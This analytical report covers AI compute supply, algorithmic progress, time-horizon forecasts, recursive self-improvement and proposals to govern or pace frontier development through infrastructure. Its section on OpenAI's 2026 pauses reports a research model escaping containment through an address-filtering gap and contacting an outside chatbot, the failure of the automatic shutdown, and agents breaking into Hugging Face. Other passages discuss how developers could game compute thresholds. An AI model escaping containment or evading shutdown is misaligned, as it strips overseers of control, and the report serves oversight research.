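The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that China's chip shortage will worsen as its demand grows. It calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Those chips would equal more than three times Huawei's estimated output for the year. An export licence can therefore add more to China's computing power than several years of domestic progress.

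The argument that hardware limits mainly slow progress is stronger for Chinese companies than for universities. Chinese companies have changed how they build and run models, but they still pursue the same goals as American developers: reasoning, programming and agents that work for long periods. Many academics, by contrast, have given up training large models and work on other questions.

If Beijing released the H200s in Hong Kong, the way Chinese developers used them would help show how the shortage had affected their work. If they used the chips to train much larger models of the same kind, the shortage would mainly have slowed them down. If they kept the H200s for serving users and went on training on Ascend chips, the controls would have caused a more lasting change.

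## Judging how infrastructure limits affect the pace of progress

Turning a forecast of chips and data centres into a forecast of AI capability takes four steps:

1. Estimate how much compute the world will have.
2. Estimate how much of it the leading developers will use for R&D.
3. Add the effect of better algorithms, which let developers do more with the same compute.
4. Estimate how much more capable the resulting models will be.

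Forecasts of computing supply have been fairly accurate so far. The later steps in the reasoning are less reliable, especially the last, because models have recently improved at programming tasks faster than one would expect from the growth in compute.

### Supply forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 study of training runs in 2030 estimated how large a run could be if only one thing limited it:

| Limit | Expected by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
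|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips available for one run | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400–20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within each update | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. Power looked like the tightest limit, followed by chips.

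Colossus 2 already has 1.2 GW of IT power, so it has reached the forecast range for a single campus four years early. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP over 270 days would need about 22 million H100-equivalents, 15 times as many as Colossus 2 has. The largest site's computing capacity would have to double every year to reach that number by the end of 2030. It has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so the forecast could still hold if growth slowed considerably. But Meta's Hyperion would provide only about a quarter of the total even at its full planned size of 5.2 million H100-equivalents, so a developer would probably have to link several campuses.

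Chips have kept pace too. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and its fleet has recently grown about fourfold a year. Growth of 1.6-fold a year would bring the fleet to 20 million by the end of 2030, and 2.25-fold would bring it to 100 million, Epoch AI's central estimate for that date.

The 2024 study described how much compute companies could put into a training run, and as far as outsiders know, none has tried to use that much. The largest known run, Grok 4's, used a tenth of the compute that Colossus 2 could deliver in 100 days. Developers have also moved much of their compute to reinforcement learning and experiments, so the size of the largest run is a less reliable measure of progress than it was in 2024.

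The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes three possible paths to 2030. AI progress could slow because data or energy runs short, continue at its present rate, or accelerate because AI speeds up AI research. The report does not commit to one of these paths, which is reasonable because the supply figures are compatible with all three.

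### How long developers can grow by taking a larger share

The world supply of AI chips limits the leading developers less today than it probably will in a few years. According to Epoch AI, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were in operation if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of those in operation.

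Both companies have been growing faster than the industry. OpenAI's data centres drew up to 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. With better chips as well, its compute grew about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If two companies start with 20% of the total and keep growing at these rates, then

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

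Their share is 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five, which Epoch AI gives as about 80%. They would reach 100% seven months later, so their growth has to slow down before then. The date depends heavily on the starting share and on how fast the rest of the industry grows:

| Starting share | Developers' growth | World growth | Years to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (two companies) | 4-fold | 3-fold | 4.8 |
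| 20% (two companies) | 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.9 |
| 20% (two companies) | 4-fold | 2-fold | 2.0 |
| 45% (five companies) | 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.0 |

The limit may arrive sooner than any of these figures suggest. Google and Meta earn a great deal from recommendation systems and advertising, and would be unlikely to move the chips that run them to language models at current prices. If leading developers had access to only half of the world's compute, the two companies in the first row would reach their limit after 3.2 years. Epoch AI also warns that the growth rates are based on too few years of data to be treated as stable trends.

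Once a developer can no longer increase its share of the world's compute, its own compute grows only as fast as the total. Companies were on course to spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres in 2026, almost 1% of world economic output. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, spending would have to roughly triple every year to keep compute growing fourfold annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed $9 trillion by 2029, or about 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI considers such growth possible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy.

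If spending on chips stopped rising, growth in computing power would slow gradually. Companies would keep buying as many chips each year as before, and the chips would keep improving. If this happened after a year in which the world's compute had tripled, the total would grow about 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, ignoring retired chips.

Developers can also move chips from serving customers to R&D, but this gives only a one-time gain. Raising the R&D share from half to three quarters gives researchers 1.5 times as much compute. If total compute grows fourfold a year, they would have had that much three and a half months later anyway.

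### How much progress comes from better algorithms

Researchers often combine compute and algorithms in one quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a new method achieves the same result with half the compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical analysis of hundreds of published models, estimated that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.5-fold a year. Physical compute grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period. On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms contributed a little under 40% of the growth in effective compute.

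*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a strong reason to doubt that 40% of progress would continue if compute stopped growing. The researchers tested the main inventions of the period by replacing one component at a time in a small modern language model with its older version, then measuring how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well.

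Most of the inventions saved less than a factor of two. Together they saved a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 given by multiplying the individual savings, because some of the inventions solve the same problem. Gundlach and colleagues estimated from other research that the inventions they had not tested saved a further factor of less than ten, which would bring the total to under 100, far short of 22,000.

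Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gains by comparing designs at different scales. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM, which reads text in order. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gives an advantage of about 350-fold, with no new invention in between. Adopting the 20-to-1 rule adds another factor of 3.7 at that scale. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

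Some of the apparently steady improvement in algorithms may come from running the same algorithms on more compute. As training runs grow, the transformer seems to improve every year relative to the LSTM, but not relative to an earlier transformer. A forecaster who assumes that compute growth halves while algorithms keep improving at the old rate would then be too optimistic, because slower compute growth also delays some of the algorithmic gains.

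The exact numbers are much less certain than the basic point that some algorithms gain more from scale than others. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, so the 350-fold figure is a very long extrapolation. The earlier statistical analysis found this effect negligible, but compute and algorithms improved together in its historical data, which makes their effects hard to separate. A controlled comparison of two designs is better evidence, even on tiny models.

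Neither study covers the reasoning methods that spread from late 2024. These methods brought an estimated tenfold saving in pre-training compute, which is a large algorithmic gain in a short time, and smaller models benefited too. Future progress may therefore depend less on scale than progress between 2012 and 2023 did. But the reinforcement learning these methods use needs a lot of compute itself, so they aren't a clear example of progress without more chips.

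### How time horizons would respond to slower compute growth

Effective compute is only an input. To forecast capability, a planner also needs a measure of what models can do, and the most widely used one is the time horizon. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, defines it by the length of task that a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

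1. METR pays skilled people to attempt software tasks and records how long the successful ones take.
2. It runs a model six times on each task.
3. It fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the human time. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the model usually finishes several times faster. The model's chance of success varies between such tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest.

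From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked how much of this growth would remain if compute grew more slowly. They assumed that the horizon depends on effective compute and that algorithms improve through experiments, which take compute. Slower growth in R&D compute then has two effects. Training runs grow more slowly, and researchers improve their algorithms more slowly because they can do fewer experiments. Since both the horizon and compute had grown at steady rates, the result is a simple proportion:

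growth of time horizon = constant × growth of R&D compute

Growth here means doublings per year. If compute doubled every year rather than quadrupling, the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

Under Whitfill and colleagues' formula, doubling compute always multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. They tested this by comparing models of different sizes from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers had used the same methods. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation, and 95% after a correction for the unusual amounts of text some of the models were trained on. The gains flattened somewhat among the largest models. The researchers called their evidence limited, and they estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks rather than measuring them directly.

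They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections from 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because models reach fewer of them before the slowdown begins.

### What METR measured in November 2026

Progress has since been much faster than either of those paths. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. METR's older tasks had become too easy to give reliable results above 16 hours.

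A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold each year. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's R&D compute and its models' time horizons grew at almost the same rate up to 2025, so their formula would require compute to grow about tenfold too. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold, so the relationship between the two growth rates, which the formula treats as constant, has changed. The slowdown they predicted can't be tested yet because it hasn't begun.

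The faster pace makes any slowdown less important for the next few milestones. The table starts from 27 hours in November 2026 and counts a month as 167 working hours and a year as 2,000:

| 50% time horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Half that pace from now on |
|---|---|---|
| One month | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One year | October 2028 | August 2030 |

If compute growth halved immediately and the formula applied starting from today's pace, models would still reach a one-month horizon sooner than under Whitfill and colleagues' original trend. A slowdown that began in 2028 would come too late to affect that milestone.

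These dates depend on whether the recent pace lasts. One likely cause is the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, which can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI found that progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, has been faster since reasoning models appeared. Developers have focused on these subjects, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress had not clearly accelerated on a test that models took without outside tools, although Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data.

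The doubling time looks reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis but allowed for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would move the dates in the table by about four months at the current pace.

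How much progress each doubling represents is less clear. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. The recent speed-up is more impressive as a result, because models had already passed 30 minutes by early 2025 and further gains were harder to make.

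The largest objection is that METR's tasks are unlike ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of METR's 80% horizon with figures OpenAI and Google have published for tasks inside their companies. For the same models, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026 and put this at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies an internal figure of about 12 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did.

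The ratios are rough because Naam's METR figures are reconstructions from a general benchmark index, and real work may include tasks that nobody could complete. But METR has found the same thing in milder form. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and models do worse on messier ones. Anyone forecasting infrastructure's effect on the economy should treat the table as a guide to well-specified programming tasks and expect other work to lag by an unknown amount.

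### Whether AI could speed up research without more chips

All of these forecasts would change if AI systems could do most AI research. Whitfill and colleagues excluded this possibility by treating compute for experiments as the only input to algorithmic progress. If research labour mattered more, a developer could use its existing chips to run many AI systems as researchers and keep improving its models after compute stopped growing.

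AI already seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The ratio falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

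Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and saw no obvious bottleneck in the next year. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

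Whether the acceleration can compound without more chips depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. This number, σ, describes how easily one can replace the other in research. A standard formula is

research effort = (a × compute^p + (1 − a) × labour^p)^(1/p), with p = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here a is the weight given to compute. With equal weights and a fixed number of chips, adding AI researchers increases research effort as follows:

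| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough clever work on small experiments can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers soon makes little difference because there aren't enough chips to test their ideas.

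Acceleration also requires that new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If compute and labour are substitutes, better algorithms let a developer run more AI researchers, who find further improvements. This process sustains itself as long as the extra research outweighs the growing difficulty. If compute and labour are complements, the process can sustain itself only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find, even for a research team of fixed size. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider that condition implausible.

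### Why Whitfill and Wu got two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants as much research as possible for its money buys more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to salaries. The elasticity measures the size of this response, so an elasticity of 2 means that the company uses 2% more compute per employee when salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

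The first version of the estimate gave an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to salaries, so companies used so much more of it that it took a growing share of their research spending. This suggests that compute and labour are substitutes.

The second version counted experiments close to the size of a frontier model instead of compute, on the assumption that researchers need larger experiments as models grow. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

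The two results differ because compute became cheaper while full-size experiments became more expensive. If arithmetic gets 26% cheaper each year and frontier training runs grow fivefold, the cost of one full-size experiment rises 3.7-fold a year. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. Buyers do this with a substitute when its price falls, as in the first version, and with something they can't replace when its price rises, as in the second.

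The data are too poor to decide between the two estimates. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute. They assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changes in their data, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

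Denain and Wu's later figures suggest a very different ratio for OpenAI in 2024, with 9.4 times as much spent on other R&D compute as on final training runs. The sources may differ partly because they count different things as training. A wrong ratio wouldn't bias the estimates if it were equally wrong everywhere, but the share spent on final runs probably varied a good deal as companies grew from small laboratories into large businesses.

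The choice between the two versions depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. AI researchers might get better at predicting large-scale results from small ones, which would loosen the limit, but the findings of Gundlach and colleagues are a reason for caution. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was modest in small models and enormous in large ones, so someone who tested only one small size would have underestimated it. Testing at several small sizes would have revealed the trend, however, which is how Gundlach and colleagues found it.

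Theoretical work hasn't settled how much infrastructure limits affect the pace of AI progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training as separate possible bottlenecks, along with human labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) analyses how AI labour could replace human labour but deliberately leaves out limits on training and experiments. Such a model can show that AI might take over the researchers' part of the work without showing that the work would then need no additional chips.

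### What explains Anthropic's acceleration

Anthropic's recent progress is only a partial test of how much compute limits matter, because AI labour and compute both increased there. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR attributed too much of the acceleration to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, so some of the acceleration comes from the extra compute. METR had excluded faster growth in training compute, but training is only part of R&D compute.

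Tadepalli uses a model in which

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

The elasticity in this equation is 1. With fixed compute, doubling the speed of progress takes 3.5 times as much labour. If compute doubles too, twice the labour is enough. Counting the extra compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

Anthropic's spending on R&D compute rose steeply, and was probably higher in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. But it was already rising quickly before October 2025, when progress was slower, and only growth above that earlier pace can explain an acceleration. Quarterly figures for R&D compute would help settle the question. Until Anthropic publishes them, Tadepalli's objection is a good reason to treat 80% as a high estimate, though it doesn't provide a better one.

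An elasticity of 1 is also a reasonable assumption for planning, since it lies between Whitfill and Wu's two results. With that value in Tadepalli's equation, ten times as much research labour on the same chips would make software progress 3.5 times as fast. A freeze on new chips would then slow, but not stop, a developer with capable AI researchers. The estimate becomes less reliable as labour increases, because small differences in elasticity matter far more at a thousandfold increase than at a tenfold one, as the table shows.

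According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), AI research sustains its own acceleration when each improvement in AI adds more to later research than the growing difficulty of research takes away. Fast progress alone doesn't show that this is happening, because extra compute can speed up progress without affecting that balance. But a shortage of compute for experiments can keep research from meeting the condition, because ideas that nobody can test don't improve the next model.

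Burtsev also finds that the time it takes to develop each generation of models limits the speed of progress. If each generation takes six months and doubles the effect of an initial improvement, that effect can't double more than once every six months, however much research the company does in the meantime. Part of those six months is spent on training and testing, which take longer with fewer chips. Even a company whose AI systems did all the research would therefore have a reason to build more data centres.

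## What governments can observe and limit through infrastructure

A government that wants to supervise or slow AI development can start with data centres, because large ones are hard to hide and only a few companies can supply their chips. From outside, it can find these sites and estimate their power fairly well, but it can't see which model the chips are training. Any rule about models therefore depends on developers' records or on inspectors inside the company.

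### Why regulators are interested in chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for regulating AI through its hardware. The 19 researchers, some of them at OpenAI, argued that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large clusters are detectable, suppliers can refuse to sell chips, and regulators can count chips and look up their speed. Algorithms and data lack these properties because anyone who obtains a copy can make more. The chip supply chain is also very concentrated. Even the chipmaker TSMC depends on a single company, ASML in the Netherlands, for its most advanced lithography machines.

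A government can use computing infrastructure to find out who is building large AI systems, to direct chips towards some users, or to enforce rules by cutting others off, as the United States does with export controls. Sastry and colleagues warned that badly designed rules could invade privacy and concentrate power, and recommended exempting small-scale computing.

The argument that governments can observe and limit AI development through infrastructure applies best to the largest training runs. It weakens as better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires, and as developers learn to spread training over several sites.

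### What satellite images and permits show

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that its database covers 44% of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites. The rest is presumably in smaller sites, unidentified sites, and countries with few public records. A government could find a larger share of the compute within its own borders, because it can demand records from utilities and chip sellers.

The quality of outside evidence depends on the question:

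| Question | Main outside evidence | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Is a large site under construction? | Satellite images, building permits | Good |
| How much power can it use? | Cooling equipment, permits for turbines and substations | Fairly good, usually within a factor of 1.4 |
| How many chips does it hold, and which? | The owner's known purchases | Much weaker |
| Who uses it? | Company filings, press reports | Patchy, because contracts are often secret |
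| What job is running? | Almost none | Poor |

Outside evidence can be more complete than a company's own statements. In Southaven, regulators counted more than twice as many gas turbines as SpaceXAI had acknowledged. But when Colossus 1 changed from training Grok to serving Anthropic's customers, the buildings and chips stayed the same, so a satellite image could not have revealed the change.

The local utility might notice more, since a large synchronous training run makes power demand rise and fall sharply. Looking for these swings would be an unreliable test, because developers already smooth them to protect the grid and could do the same to hide a run.

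An estimate of a site's power gives an upper limit on how much training the site can do. But a government looking for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to watch every site of about 25 MW or more, and most of them are probably used for something else.

### Compute thresholds in EU and US state law

Lawmakers have used training compute to decide which developers have extra duties:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
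|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Start | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main duties | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | Publish information about the model, report serious incidents | Similar to California's |

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties in California and New York, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. None of the three laws limits how much compute a developer may use or requires permission before training.

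The time a cluster needs to reach a threshold follows from the formula for available compute. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 100,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds:

| Cluster | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 29 days | 292 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| All of Colossus 2 | 5 hours | 2 days |

Training in 8-bit arithmetic could cut these times by up to half. At $2.40 per GPU-hour, the chip time costs about $17 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $170 million for 10²⁶. A well-funded start-up can afford to cross the EU's threshold, but few small companies can afford to cross the American one.

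Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B exceeded the EU threshold but not the American one, that Grok 3 and Grok 4 exceeded both, and that DeepSeek-V3 exceeded neither. GPT-4.5 is harder to classify because Epoch AI's two estimates fall on opposite sides of California's threshold. Only OpenAI has the records to show whether the model exceeded it, and any regulator would have to rely on those records.

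### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

California's definition of training compute includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A developer therefore can't avoid a threshold simply by moving compute from pre-training to later stages, but it may be able to dispute which compute counts.

Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and 8 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, and that four fifths of the reinforcement learning compute goes into generating attempts, as in INTELLECT-2. The total is 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above California's threshold. If the developer leaves out the compute used to generate attempts, the total falls to 6.6 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. Including that compute seems closer to the purpose of the law, since the model needs those attempts to learn.

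The level of capability that a fixed compute threshold corresponds to also changes over time. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. Reasoning methods have already produced a larger jump. Distillation can add abilities with very little compute. The s1 project, for example, used about 10¹⁹ FLOP for training, a millionth of the EU threshold.

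None of the thresholds includes the compute a model uses after training. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to generate a million tokens of reasoning. It could do this 50 million times before using 10²⁵ FLOP, and none of that compute would count towards its legal total, even though the reasoning improves its answers. A regulator could try to limit inference as well, but this would be difficult because the same chips may serve customers in the afternoon and run automated AI researchers at night.

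Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, but it is more useful for deciding which developers to examine, because they can estimate it before training begins, when there is no finished model to test. The EU allows for mistakes in both directions. The Commission can classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users, and a developer can argue that a model above the compute threshold poses no such risk. California's process is slower and relies on annual recommendations to the legislature on updating the definitions.

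OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under EU and state law, depends on the legal compute thresholds. The company manages the most serious risks through its older Preparedness Framework, which doesn't depend on those thresholds.

### Proposals to pace development

In 2026 the debate moved from reporting on models to slowing their development. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build the tools to slow development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A few days later it had 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). OpenAI offered to contribute to building the tools, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.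 The employees proposed no particular limit, so their request would change nothing at a data centre until someone had designed the tools.

Dario Amodei's proposals are more specific, and they have changed. In a June essay, he called for compulsory outside testing of models above a compute threshold (summarised in *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts*, 2026). In September, he called for evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, followed by coordination among democratic countries and finally with authoritarian ones (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). On 30 November, he added an outline for legislation (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

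*AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes the main parts of that outline. Companies would have to assess the risks of every frontier model when training or internal use begins, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Amodei earlier considered a cap on the compute used to make models more capable. He now prefers to stop models that reach a certain level of ability without matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for making models safer.

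Each measure would need different information from data centres:

| Measure | What an inspector would need |
|---|---|
| Cap on compute for capability research | Records of every job, and a rule for separating research from safety work and serving |
| Blocking a training run | Notice before it starts, tests of the unfinished model, proof that the run has stopped |
| Wait of 60–90 days before a new model helps with research | Records of which model each internal job uses |
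| Embedded evaluators | Access to these records and to the staff who can explain them |

Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that limits on inputs such as compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that they are also fairly easy to game. For example, when a model generates attempts at tasks for reinforcement learning, it is technically running inference, so a developer could report this part of training under the same heading as answering customers. To tell the two apart, an inspector would have to know how the output was used.

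The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps to build a better one. But the chips would remain free for other work, and researchers could continue with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. These figures depend on the forecasting model's many assumptions. The explanation for the small effect is more convincing than the exact figures, because it requires only that the previous AI model be slightly worse than the new one. In September, Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two, but this measure alone probably wouldn't achieve that.

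Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. According to Parekh, the start moved from November to January. Leaving 100,000 H100s idle for six weeks would lose about $240 million in rent, but Anthropic can use the chips for experiments or customers in the meantime.

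Other commitments are looser. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, takes its terms to mean that companies should press ahead and police themselves. OpenAI's leaders published their own call for limits on the same day as Amodei's outline, but Parekh found that it included no role for government and no means of enforcement.

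### How OpenAI stopped its own training

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the best evidence that a developer can stop frontier work on its own clusters. In August, the company delayed its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the delay as possibly the first such commitment by a frontier developer. Later that month, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. Under a new rule that came with the pause, monitoring software should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff have to pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm (Fortune, 2026).

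The rule was soon tested. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the alert came within 15 minutes and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

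OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools. It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. It also abandoned the training run and planned to retrain that model from the start. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October and describes a central system that can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

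These events show that stopping a run is technically possible and that the stopping mechanism needs regular testing. They are weaker evidence that a government could enforce a pause, because the public learned of the pause and its end from OpenAI. Satellite images would probably have shown very little, since the company kept serving customers from much of the same infrastructure.

A government might have more leverage over the companies that own the chips. At Abilene, for example, it could order Oracle to cut off OpenAI's access, without relying on OpenAI's software. But this would also stop any safety work and customer service on those chips.

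Resuming work after a partial stop takes longer than stopping it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many jobs had to wait until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems, with safety work given priority. Monitoring also creates a continuing need for extra compute. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the increase at 20% during development, so the same chips complete about a sixth less work.

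### Objections to limits

Critics doubt that the companies asking for limits should help to write them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to giving Amodei so much influence and notes that Anthropic was ahead commercially when he called for a slowdown. A leading company has an interest in rules that hold back its competitors. METR's finding that Anthropic is developing models twice as fast as a year earlier strengthens the criticism (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports little enthusiasm outside the company for the November proposals.

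Regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, could also produce weak rules. In June, OpenAI proposed writing the Californian and New York laws and an Illinois bill, SB 315, into federal law and then preventing states from setting their own rules (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. His version is less convenient for a large developer, which counts somewhat in his favour.

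High thresholds reduce the burden on small companies but may not remove it. According to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that the $500 million revenue thresholds in some bills spare them the cost of compliance. They may, for instance, have large customers who expect the same paperwork from every supplier.

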